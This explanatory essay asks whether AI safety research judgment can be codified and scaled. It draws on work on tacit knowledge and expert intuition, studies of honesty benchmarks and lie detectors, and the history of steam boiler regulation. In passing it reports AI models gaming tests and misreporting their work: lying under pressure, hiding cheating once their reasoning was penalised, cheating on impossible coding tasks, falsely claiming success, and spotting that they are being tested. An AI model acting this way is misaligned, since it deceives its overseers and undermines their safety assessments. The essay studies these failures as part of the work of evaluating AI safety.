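# Forecasting whether AI safety expertise can be codified and scaled

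## What safety expertise is and what it means to codify it

AI safety is the field of research and practice that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Alignment research is the branch that studies how to make a system pursue the goals its developers and users intend, and how to detect when it does not. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A typical problem is deception, such as when a model reports that it has finished a task it never did. Its developers need to know how often this happens and whether a change in training would stop it.

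Safety expertise is the knowledge and judgment that people use to choose, carry out and interpret this research, and to decide whether a system is safe enough. Few people have much of it. MATS, an organisation that prepares newcomers for careers in the field, held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others was a major bottleneck. Each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality drops, so even organisations with the money to hire turn promising candidates away and choose people who need little supervision. MATS acknowledges that these are impressions from interviews, not a count. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of documents on hiring, similarly found a good supply of young researchers but too few senior ones to guide them.

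The shortage would matter less if AI developed slowly. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he worries most about a scenario in which AI systems take over the work of building more capable AI and speed it up enormously, while safety work still depends on people, who are slow and scarce. Those people would run out of time unless little safety work was needed or developers chose to slow down.

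Codifying safety expertise means putting what the experts know into a form that works without them, such as a written rule, a checklist, a software tool, a course or a trained model. Scaling it means making the same quality of judgment available for far more work, through more people or more copies of a model.

### One study, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new training method makes a model less deceptive. The method might be a form of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, in this case honest answers. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested a method of this kind in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. They took Chinese models that give false or evasive answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and fine-tuned them on honest answers about unrelated subjects.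 The models then told the truth about the censored subjects more often, though not always.

The share of such a study that another person or a machine could take over depends on how well people can check each part. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has clear criteria of success and an answer that experts agree is right, while a fuzzy task lacks such criteria and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, anyone can confirm that a picture contains a bus, even if nobody can define exactly what makes something a bus. A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which people make systematic errors in judging the output, so asking more people does not help much.

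| Step | What the researcher does | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | Decides that this method deserves the next few months | Fuzzy, hard to supervise |
| Choose a proxy | Picks something measurable to stand in for deception | Fuzzy, hard to supervise |
| Write the code | Builds the training and testing scripts | Crisp, with judgment calls inside |
| Run the experiment | Trains the model and collects scores | Crisp |
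| Look for artefacts | Searches for other causes of the change in score | Fuzzy until someone names a suspect, then largely crisp |
| Interpret the result | Decides what the model has stopped doing | Fuzzy, often hard to supervise |
| Draw a conclusion about use | Judges how the model will behave with real users | Fuzzy, hard to supervise |

Choosing the question draws on research taste, the skill of judging, before the results are in, which questions and approaches will prove worthwhile. The AI Alignment Forum's *Research Taste* page describes it as an intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry, and MATS calls it perhaps the most essential and elusive skill to cultivate. An experienced researcher might drop the new method because something similar failed last year, or because even a success would not change how companies train their models, but nobody finds out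 for certain whether dropping it was right.

The next step is to choose a proxy, because nobody can directly observe how a model would behave in the situations that matter most. A quiz of factual questions is an obvious but poor proxy for honesty. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, point out that such quizzes mostly measure accuracy (whether the model's beliefs are true), while honesty concerns whether the model's statements match its beliefs. They first put a model in a situation that rewards a false answer, such as speaking for a company with something to hide, and record what it states. They then ask it about the same matter neutrally, several times, to establish what it believes. They count a lie if the statement made under pressure contradicts that belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation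 of 0.87) and less honest (−0.60). A researcher who used the quiz could therefore report progress on a model that had become less honest.

Machines have taken over more of the coding and experiment running than any other part of the work. Jan Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that Anthropic's Claude models already produced almost all of his team's research code and could handle standard fine-tuning and testing runs mostly on their own. But Bowkis and colleagues warn that such tasks involve small decisions that are easy to miss. In their example, an AI agent names a test file "scheming_test.py". The code runs perfectly, but the model under test may read the name, infer that it is being tested for scheming, and behave accordingly.

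*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that a model's rate of deception dropped from 21% to 17 or 18% after honesty-directed training. Before concluding that the model became more honest, a researcher would look for artefacts, which are features of the set-up that could have produced the change on their own. The grader is one possible source, because in part of the study a single model, GPT-5.1, both supplied the training reward and scored the outcome. Some of the measured effect may therefore reflect how that model judges.

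Africa and Pfau (2026) found a less obvious artefact in *Models Don't Seem to Be Dishonest in the Way Humans Are*. They had a model reason about whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, then trained it on its own reasoning, ending with the correct answer in some versions and the wrong one in others. They then tested it on the censored Chinese topics that Casademunt and colleagues had assembled. In four versions of the training, the model's use of the Chinese government's framing fell by about 14 percentage points, whether the training answers were true or false. Further training of any kind seems to have caused the drop. If Africa and Pfau had trained only on true answers, they would have seemed to have a working honesty method. Recognising the need for a comparison with false answers takes expertise, although running it is a crisp task.

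Interpretation is harder still, because "less deceptive" can describe several different changes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be manipulating its owner, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. To tell which, the owner would have to see what the dog does when they are plainly sceptical. A language model's false statement can likewise be a reflex or a plan. It can also be role-play, if the model takes the prompt as an invitation to play a part, or sincere, if something in the prompt has changed what the model treats as true. Training that removes a reflex may not affect planned deception. Such cases are hard to label consistently even when all the facts are available. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors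 Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 re-examined the candidate lies with complete information about the correct answers, and about a quarter of the labels changed.

The researcher must still judge what the result implies about the model's overall safety, which is what a company deciding whether to release it cares about. A fall in deception on one test may not carry over to another. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared models before and after instruction tuning, the standard training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Deception fell by as much as 70% in a cooperative task about nutrition and 24% in one about charity, but in strategic tasks, including a bargaining game, the tuned models often became more deceptive. The researcher also has to weigh the new result alongside other researchers'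 results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a model is safe but all rest on the same unproven assumption about how models work. The papers are very reassuring if counted as separate pieces of evidence, but if the assumption fails, they all fail together. Real use would eventually expose the mistake, though for a dangerous system that may be too late.

Leike observes that decisions of taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's research time. That may well be true, and if so, automating the rest would probably save a lot of time. But how long a decision takes is a poor guide to how much it matters. In the deception study, choosing the proxy might take only an afternoon and still determine the direction of the result.

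### What codification asks of the expert

Much of the knowledge the researcher uses in these steps is tacit, meaning that the researcher has not put it into words and perhaps cannot. For example, someone who has read thousands of model transcripts may sense that a model is playing along with a test but be unable to name the cue. "Tacit" describes how a person holds knowledge, while "fuzzy" describes a task, and either can occur without the other. Recognising a bus relies on tacit knowledge, but the result is easy to check. A written procedure for adding up safety evidence can be fully explicit and still be wrong in a way that no reviewer notices.

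A rule or checklist requires the most explanation, since the expert must notice what they do and state it so that a stranger can follow. Ren and colleagues did this for designing honesty tests, and they say their principles emerged through trial and revision. One principle is to avoid stock names such as "John Doe", because these make a prompt look like a test. Another is to avoid prompts that claim new evidence has come to light, because the model might reasonably change its mind. A newcomer can apply the principle about names at once, but applying the one about evidence requires judging whether a given prompt would change a model's mind, so it removes only part of the original difficulty.

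An expert who creates a software tool or a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method) makes the decisions once and builds them in. Anyone can run the 1,000 public questions in MASK, for example, and get a score without knowing why the prompts look as they do. Its designers keep another 500 private so that they can notice if developers start training to the test. On a sample of 150 examples, the automated scoring agreed with the designers' manual labels 86.4% of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on the study. If scoring errors are equally common before and after training, they will mostly make a real difference harder to see. But if the training method changes the model's style of answering, it can also change which answers the scorer misreads, and this can create a difference that isn't real. Someone has to think to check for this, because the score doesn't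 show which of the two has happened.

Courses and apprenticeships transfer the knowledge to another person. In a course, the expert has to explain it and set exercises. An apprenticeship requires much less explanation because the learner watches, tries and gets corrected, so it can pass on things the expert has never articulated. But every apprentice takes up the expert's time, which is the resource the field lacks. Apprenticeships are also slow. Organisations told MATS that a three-month fellowship is often too short to show whether somebody can work independently or only performs well under close supervision.

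Training a model requires examples instead of explanations, such as research proposals ranked by an expert or transcripts labelled by one. Training finds whatever patterns connect the examples to the expert's verdicts, including patterns the expert could not have described. Leike proposes creating a set of training examples for research taste. He also suggests a hybrid, in which researchers write a rubric (written criteria for scoring work), let automated researchers optimise against it, and revise it until it is hard to cheat. The obstacle is that alignment, as Carlsmith notes, is a young field with few examples of excellent work to learn from and few people qualified to give feedback.

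Expertise that cannot be written down might still be copied. The evidence that experts struggle to explain their judgment is a strong reason to doubt checklists, but a much weaker reason to doubt apprenticeship or model training, because both can work without a stated rule. Those methods are limited by the number of good examples and the hours that experts can spare.

### Three questions in one forecast

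Forecasting whether safety expertise can be codified and scaled therefore requires working out whether a copy of an expert's judgment can match the expert on familiar problems, whether it stays good on new ones, and whether anyone can tell if it does.

The lie detectors that Hopkins and colleagues built show how far apart the first two answers can be. They fine-tuned models to judge from a transcript whether the model had lied, using about 5,000 examples for each training run. They measured success by AUROC, roughly the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen truth, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On kinds of lie that appeared in training, the score rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it stayed at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model without the fine-tuning. The detectors seem to have learned surface features of each situation.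 Training on cases where a model falsely denied one ability helped to catch false denials of skill at chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. A detector is much simpler than a researcher, and this is one set of experiments on mid-sized models. Still, the pattern suggests that a copied expert's performance on familiar cases may be a poor guide to its performance on unfamiliar ones, which make up most of safety research.

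The third question is separate because a copy can be good without anyone being able to show it, or bad while looking good. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, faced a similar problem when testing lie detectors. A fair test needs statements that are certainly lies, so somebody must first establish that the model believes otherwise, which is itself a form of lie detection. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to conceal things and found, for most, only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. They then trained 13 models of their own whose written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. Detectors that did not read the reasoning had a median accuracy of 0.81–0.85 on lies that a prompt had requested, but only 0.50–0.65 on these 13 models. A detector that did read it scored 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues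 concede that their way of choosing the models was almost bound to favour it.

The third question hardly arises for the crisp steps of the deception study, since people will usually notice when a script fails. Researchers disagree about the other steps. Leike expects that people will be able to follow what a human-level automated researcher does, because alignment research is their own area of expertise. Carlsmith is less sure, because researchers assessing a colleague's paper also rely on knowing the colleague, and they usually have better grounds to believe that a colleague was honestly trying to get it right than that an AI system was. He adds that human experts already disagree about which existing alignment research is good. If two senior researchers would interpret the same four-point fall in deception differently, a model that gives one of their interpretations has copied an opinion,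 and the match is not yet evidence that the opinion is correct.

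## Theories of why some judgment resists being written down

### Knowing more than one can tell

In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) argued that people know things they cannot put into words. A cyclist can balance without being able to say how, and may ride well while believing a wrong explanation. Polanyi explained this by distinguishing what people attend to from what they rely on. The cyclist attends to the ride and relies on many small muscular movements. A doctor diagnosing a patient attends to the disease and relies on slight signs in their appearance. People can usually describe what they attend to, but they often have only a vague idea of what they rely on.

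Focusing on the details of a skill while performing it tends to spoil the performance, much as a batsman who watches the bat misses the ball. Polanyi still thought analysis could help in training, because studies of movement can identify some of a skill's components. But pupils have to discover for themselves how to put the components together, because no instruction covers that. Polanyi thought every rule and definition leaves a similar gap, since people have to understand it before it can guide them.

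Some of Polanyi's own evidence suggests that judgment can be learned without being written down. In an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, people saw nonsense syllables flash up, and an electric shock followed certain ones. They soon began to expect the shock at the right syllables, but when asked which syllables those were, they named the wrong ones. They had learned from examples and consequences without ever having a rule, and a language model does something comparable in training. But they could learn this way only because the shock came promptly and showed them whether they had been right.

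Experts who cannot explain a judgment when asked directly may still reveal its basis when questioned in detail about particular cases. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how. The researchers then asked them about particular cases in detail and identified a set of cues, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Follow-up work confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a training programme for new staff.

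An interviewer could do the same with a safety researcher who senses that a model is playing along with a test, and would probably get a list of cues. But safety researchers often have no equivalent of the blood tests that showed which of the nurses' hunches were right, so the list might mix real signs with superstitions.

### Which kind of tacit knowledge research taste is

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into three types by what makes it hard to explain. Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words but hasn't been, because somebody is keeping a secret or doesn't realise what the listener needs to know. Much of what Collins found when he studied how scientists learned to build a new laser was of this type. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle, and science could in principle describe it even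 if the rider cannot. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part in that community. In Collins's example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but it cannot judge how far a loaf may fall short of the ideal and still be acceptable.

Collins believes that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit. He sees no way to do this for collective knowledge by small steps from what we know now, though he allows that some genius may find one. The three types are easy to confuse because they usually occur together and people learn all three by spending time with those who have the knowledge.

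Research taste seems to mix several kinds of tacit knowledge, and a large share is relational, meaning that it could be written down but hasn't been. A researcher who drops an idea because something similar failed last year is using a fact that could be recorded in a paragraph of a shared log. Laboratories rarely publish their abandoned projects or their reasons for distrusting a benchmark, so to newcomers this knowledge looks like a senior colleague's instinct. Little of taste is bodily, but the feel for transcripts that comes from reading thousands of them resembles somatic knowledge, because practice has sharpened the reader's perception without giving them words for what they notice.

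The rest of this judgment is collective, and researchers learn it from one another. It includes what makes a question interesting and how many comparisons an experiment needs to be convincing. "Safe enough" is the same kind of standard as the baker's acceptable loaf. But newcomers can absorb a community's standard only if the community has one, and alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is good. Someone who trains in one group may therefore pick up that group's taste and mistake it for the field's.

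Collins, writing before large language models existed, argued that machines lack collective knowledge because they do not share our social life. Models trained on a community's writing now follow many conventions that nobody stated as rules, so he probably underestimated what machines can learn, at least when the knowledge leaves traces in text. Safety researchers work out much of what they find convincing in meetings and private messages, and less of that ends up in training data.

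### What it costs to write things down

In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000), the economists Cowan, David and Foray argue that much knowledge stays tacit simply because writing it down would cost more than it would return. They also complain that the idea of tacit knowledge has become "unproductively amorphous" (quoted by the management researcher Chris Kimble in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*). People use the term both for knowledge that nobody could put into words and for knowledge that somebody could articulate with some effort.

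Cowan and Foray (1997), in *The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge*, divide codification into building a model of the knowledge, creating a language for it and writing the messages. The writing may take the least effort. For example, before Ren and colleagues could write useful questions for their honesty benchmark, they had to separate honesty from accuracy and decide what would count as a model's belief. In a young field, experts have to do much of this groundwork themselves.

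Suppose a senior researcher needs 60 hours to write a guide to spotting artefacts, and the guide saves each reader three hours. It takes twenty readers to recover the time spent writing it. If only ten people do this kind of work and the next generation of models makes the guide obsolete, it isn't worth the researcher's time. It would be well worth writing if a company ran a thousand copies of a model that each worked better with it. Cowan and Foray observed in 1997 that new technology was lowering the cost of codification and raising its value by making codified knowledge easier to spread. AI systems probably do both, since they can interview experts, draft the results, and then use what they have drafted. We should therefore expect more safety expertise to be written down even if experts get no better at explaining it.

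A written guide still depends on what its readers know. Kimble, drawing on Paul Duguid's work, describes how difficult it is to put everything a reader needs into the message itself. The message would have to define its own terms or point to a codebook, which would need another codebook to explain it. People escape this regress by using what they already know. A guide that tells researchers to "use a suitable control group" is therefore very useful to someone who already understands experiments but of little use to anyone else.

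### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Making a judgment easy to copy is worthwhile only if the judgment is good. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that expert intuition fails, while Klein had studied fire commanders and others whose intuition works. They expected to disagree about whether such intuition is good, but mostly agreed. Both regard skilled intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation reminds the expert of what they learned from earlier cases.

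Skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough for cues to reliably indicate what will happen, and a chance to learn those cues through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Fire commanders and nurses have both. People who pick stocks lack a regular environment, because a share's price already reflects any public information that could predict it. Long-range political forecasters lack one too. In a study by Philip Tetlock, highly educated specialists predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Even simple statistical rules tend to beat experts in such irregular conditions.

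Some parts of safety research meet these conditions well, but others do not. Someone who fine-tunes models every day sees within hours whether a run has failed, and can learn to recognise trouble early. Finding out whether a surprising result is real takes weeks or months, and happens only if someone repeats the experiment. Finding out whether a research programme was a good choice may take years, and researchers never learn what the programme they rejected would have found. They also have no earlier cases to learn from when they must judge how a system more capable than any before it will behave. Each generation of models also changes the environment, so cues that worked last year can mislead.

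Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness fractionated expertise and consider it the rule in most professions. An auditor may be excellent with accounts receivable but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Neither the professional nor an observer can easily tell where the skill ends, and the professional's confidence is a poor guide. Thin but repetitive evidence makes people especially overconfident. A researcher with a superb record in experiments may therefore be much less skilled at deciding whether a model is safe to release, even though colleagues will naturally defer to them on both.

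Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and infected them. His predictions came true, and his confidence in them must have grown. Something similar can happen in safety research. Carlsmith cites a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalized a model for expressing bad intentions in its written reasoning. The training hid the model's cheating without removing it. Researchers who checked only the reasoning would have kept concluding that the method worked.

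A model trained on such researchers' verdicts would reproduce their mistaken confidence along with their skill. Training it on more verdicts would make it match their judgments more closely but would not make it more accurate.

### How honest research could still mislead

Bowkis and colleagues build a larger argument on these weaknesses. They imagine a developer that uses AI agents to do a growing share of the research needed to show that the next, more capable agents are safe. This research leads to an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is scheming, meaning strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The estimate should be low, but also calibrated, so that about one in a hundred agents with an estimated risk of 1% is scheming.

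They are concerned with research that convinces everyone but is wrong. They assume that the agents doing the research are not themselves scheming, and they set aside cases where the research fails and everyone knows it, since the developer would then at least have a warning.

Judgment about AI safety is hard to write down partly because safety is hard to measure. Researchers can measure a model's capability, change the training and measure again, but for safety they have only proxies, such as honesty tests, readings of the model's internal activity, or experiments on weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. They must judge how much these proxies reveal about the model they care about.

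Somebody then has to combine the findings, which may all fail together, like the ten papers that rested on one assumption. AI agents that share training data are also likely to share blind spots, and human reviewers have biases in common. Some of these connections are obvious, as when two papers use the same technique, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can depend on one another even if no two of them appear related. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every study that assumed this was impossible fails at once.

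As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that five tests each miss a misaligned model 10% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Now suppose that a shared flaw makes all five tests miss the model in 5% of cases, perhaps because they all depend on the model being unable to tell a test from real use. Each test also misses about 5.3% of the remaining cases, independently of the others, so its overall miss rate is still 10%. All five now miss the model about 5% of the time, which is 5,000 times as often.

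| Number of tests | Chance that all miss, if independent | Chance that all miss, with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 19 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 20 |

Suppose also that one in five models is misaligned to begin with, and that safe models always pass. A model that passes one test then has about a 1 in 40 chance of being misaligned. If it passes all five, a reviewer who treats the tests as independent will put the chance at 1 in 400,000. Because the tests share a flaw, the chance is actually about 1 in 80, only half what it was after one test.

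The mistake would not show up in any single test's record, because each test misses 10% in either case. To find it, researchers would have to run all the tests on the same misaligned models and count how often the tests fail together. That requires models known to be misaligned in a relevant way, and Cooney and colleagues showed that these are hard to make even for the narrower problem of lying. The method also works only if the flaw already shows up in the models available for testing.

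Bowkis and colleagues next argue that the errors in AI-generated research will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Training on human approval discourages only the mistakes that people notice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80 draft papers contain obvious serious mistakes and 20 contain subtle ones, and that reviewers catch 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. They catch 74 bad papers and pass 26. If training then eliminates the obvious mistakes, only 20 bad papers remain, but reviewers pass 18 of them. Fewer bad papers get through than before, but reviewers now catch only 10% of the bad papers instead of 74%. If the agents also write ten times as many papers, 180 bad ones get through.

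Pressure to please reviewers does not by itself make research worse, but it makes review much less informative. Bowkis and colleagues also warn that AI agents may make mistakes that no human would think to look for, and may make some arguments that humans can't understand. As evidence that models already produce misleading work, they cite tests from spring 2026 that used impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These results show a tendency to present failure as success. But the testers knew that the tasks were impossible, so the results don't show how often such claims go unnoticed in ordinary research.

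Science usually corrects its mistakes through further research. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed in the aether, a medium thought to carry light, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. They lost time and effort to the error. By contrast, an error in a safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system, which could cause harm before anyone corrects the error. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must handle hard-to-supervise tasks reliably the first time.

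They do not estimate how likely this failure is. They acknowledge that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models' intentions appear in their reasoning or their behaviour is obviously deceptive. While that lasts, researchers can still learn from many of their mistakes. The argument applies fully only to systems that could do irreparable harm before anyone noticed a problem.

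### Judging the work or judging the worker

Reviewers can judge research partly by the process that produced it, which Carlsmith distinguishes from evaluating the output itself. A reader can judge a string theory textbook by working through its claims, or by asking who wrote and reviewed it. Most real evaluation mixes the two. A detective believes Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob doesn't seem capable of inventing it. If Bob were superintelligent, the same story would be much weaker evidence.

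When the researcher is an AI, evidence about the process could come from experiments on how the model behaves across many situations, or from tools that show what it is trying to do. Carlsmith argues that strong evidence of this kind could justify trusting work that reviewers cannot fully check. It would help a great deal against sabotage, but less with the problem Bowkis and colleagues describe, because their AI researchers have no hidden objectives and still get things wrong. A sincere researcher can overlook a flaw that five tests share. The evidence would therefore have to cover the model's competence at this kind of judgment as well as its motives, and Carlsmith does treat the problem as predicting how a model's performance carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't.

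### How unusual alignment is

Carlsmith also compares alignment with other fields. In some research, success means improving a clear number, such as how well a model predicts text. In most natural science, people have to judge whether an experiment was informative and what it implies. They have done this well because they can keep checking their judgments against experiments and mathematics. Carlsmith reserves the term "conceptual research" for work that people must evaluate mainly by thinking and arguing about it, as in philosophy and futurism, which have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. Einstein's theory of relativity introduced new concepts, but it does not count as conceptual research in this sense because others could test its predictions.

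Much alignment research is experimental, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about that part. Researchers can inspect a model's internals and repeat experiments at computer speed, which biologists cannot do with animals. He worries more about threat models, overall strategies and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough). A safety case draws on experiments, but combining their results is at least partly conceptual work.

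*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues that only the final question, whether people can safely build superintelligent AI, is much harder to check than questions in other fields. Reviewers can judge whether a safety paper is technically correct, or likely to lead to useful further work, about as well as elsewhere. Medicine has a similar difficulty. Nobody can train a model directly on whether its research cures Alzheimer's disease, because finding out takes too long. Research on AI capabilities also needs taste, since a team can easily raise a benchmark score without making a better model. Companies therefore have commercial reasons to teach AI systems good research judgment, and the methods may carry over to safety.

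This is a good reply to anyone who thinks alignment research is uniquely hard to automate, but it does less to answer Bowkis and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with the final question that it concedes. If an Alzheimer's drug doesn't work, a trial will eventually reveal that, and the damage is usually bearable. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay makes the related point that capabilities work ultimately has to succeed on measures such as revenue, while alignment work can be checked only by fallible human judgment. Carlsmith himself warns that commercial solutions might arrive only after most of the rapid growth in AI capabilities has happened.

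### Easier problems and smaller pieces

If people cannot reliably grade the hardest judgments, they might train a model on easier ones and hope that the skill carries over. Carlsmith suggests first testing whether it carries over between levels of difficulty that people can grade. Suppose researchers can check answers at difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not 3. They could train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on level 3.

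Success at level 2 is good evidence of success at level 3 if level 3 only requires longer chains of the same reasoning, but it may be very weak evidence if level 3 requires something new, such as noticing that every available test has the same flaw. Hopkins and colleagues trained lie detectors that did well on familiar kinds of lie but barely improved on unfamiliar ones, even though their designers could check the answers to both. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model may become very good at predicting their inaccurate results.

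Researchers could study this by choosing problems whose answers they have but the model doesn't. Bowkis and colleagues propose using research completed after a model's training data ends. Carlsmith suggests withholding recent string theory results from a model's training and seeing whether physicists from other specialities can use the model to reproduce them. He also suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and checking whether people who missed them do better with AI help. These experiments have clear outcomes, so AI agents could run many of them. Carlsmith hopes to use such automated empirical research to improve the checking of conceptual work.

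The other approach is to split a hard judgment into parts that people can check. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question and narrow the argument to a single disputed step, so the judge doesn't have to assess the whole. Carlsmith doubts that this works when the judge knows too little. A large team of untrained workers would struggle to evaluate new work in string theory, no matter how finely the work was divided. But the gap between human experts and an AI researcher at roughly their level would be far smaller.

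Bowkis and colleagues raise two difficulties with splitting a question into parts. First, some parts will still be fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about an ordinary one. Splitting helps only if such parts are easier to judge than the original question, and nobody yet knows how often they are. Second, someone must recombine the answers, which existing methods of this kind mostly assume is straightforward. In the five-test illustration, five careful reviewers could each correctly confirm that their own test misses 10% of misaligned models, but multiplying the figures would still be a mistake, and no reviewer had the job of checking that step. Some safety engineers already explicitly map which pieces of evidence depend on which, and this should catch the connections that people have thought of.

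### Empirical, conceptual and direct work

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, sorts alignment work by what it would take to automate it. Empirical alignment research means designing and running experiments once somebody has decided what to aim for. He expects AI agents to do a lot of this fairly soon, because it requires nearly the same abilities as AI capabilities research, which companies are already working to automate. He therefore sees little need for safety funders to speed it up.

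He counts the design of benchmarks and other measures as conceptual research rather than empirical work, although the same people usually do both and often find the design harder. Conceptual research aims to improve our understanding of what alignment is, how to achieve it and how to measure it. It is harder to automate because there is no dependable signal of progress. Useful preparation might include collecting good training examples and building benchmarks for conceptual reasoning itself. Cotton-Barratt thinks that anyone who automated conceptual research well would have almost solved the alignment problem, since the resulting systems could work out how to do the rest.

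If experiments become easy before conceptual work does, a badly chosen measure will do more damage, because thousands of agents may optimise for it. The scarce experts would then do more good by specifying what to measure than by running experiments. To do this, they would have to codify judgment that is hard to write down. For example, they would need to explain what a good test of honesty must rule out, including ways of cheating that nobody has seen yet.

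Direct alignment work means making particular AI systems more aligned, rather than learning about alignment in general. Examples include checking training data for harmful lessons, supervising a model during training and using one AI system's feedback to train another. Cotton-Barratt compares this work to engineering, and empirical research to science. Like Polanyi's cyclist, developers might become good at direct alignment work without being able to explain or measure their success. He notes that training a model to score well on the best available measures could then produce a worse result than following the developers' best guess about how to train it. But he doubts that anyone could be very confident in such a craft without better conceptual work, because it might stop working with any new generation of models.

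## How older engineering fields wrote down their expertise

Many engineering fields began as crafts, in which people could make something work without being able to explain or measure why. In some fields, people later wrote down what the best practitioners knew, and accidents became less common. In others, the written version didn't work, or it reassured people without making them safer.

### Steam boilers

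James Watt's engines ran on low-pressure steam, and he opposed higher pressures because he expected boilers to explode. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines anyway, and American steamboats soon adopted them. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboats exploded between 1816 and 1848, killing 2,562 people, according to a paper by the computer scientist Nancy Leveson (reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021).

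Engineers added safety valves, and lead plugs meant to melt if the boiler overheated, but the explosions continued. Leveson says this was because nobody yet understood what happened inside a boiler, and because the designers had assumed that owners and operators would behave sensibly, when many had a financial motive to override the safety devices.

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes how practical engineers knew from experience that explosions often followed low water in the boiler, but explained them wrongly. One popular theory held that the water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen exploded. Between 1831 and 1836, a team at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used federal money to test such theories, in part by blowing up boilers in a quarry, and disproved several. But apart from publishing the report in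 its own journal, the institute printed only 500 copies, and people on the rivers went on arguing about the causes. In 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts from the old one.

Congress passed steamboat laws in 1838 and 1852. The 1838 law required an inspection every six months but gave inspectors no criteria. Their only pay for the work was $5 per inspection from the boat's owner, and many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. The 1852 law created a federal inspection service and specified a physical test. Once a year, inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times its working level. The law also required a safety valve in a locked case and allowed inspectors to license engineers.

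To calculate explosions per person-mile (one person travelling one mile), Langlois and colleagues estimated how far people travelled on western steamboats each year. Traffic grew about 55-fold between 1825 and 1860, so the number of explosions could rise even while the risk fell. On their figures, the rate averaged 0.044 explosions per million person-miles in 1825–29, 0.008 in 1848–52, and 0.002 in 1853–60, after the second law.

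Most of the improvement therefore came before effective regulation. Builders had developed stronger boilers and a pump that kept water flowing while a boat was docked, which was when most explosions happened. The 1838 law had no measurable effect, but the 1852 law seems to have had a large one, since the earlier trend would not have reached the 1853 rate until after 1860. Another change at about the same time could explain part of the drop, but the annual pressure test is a plausible cause.

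The 1852 law did not cover factory boilers or locomotives. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported in 1881 that 170 boilers had exploded in the United States the year before, killing 259 people. The handbook *Steam* gives 198 explosions for 1887 and a similar yearly average for the previous ten years. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* puts the number of boilers in service at about 100,000 in 1890, so roughly one in 500 exploded each year.

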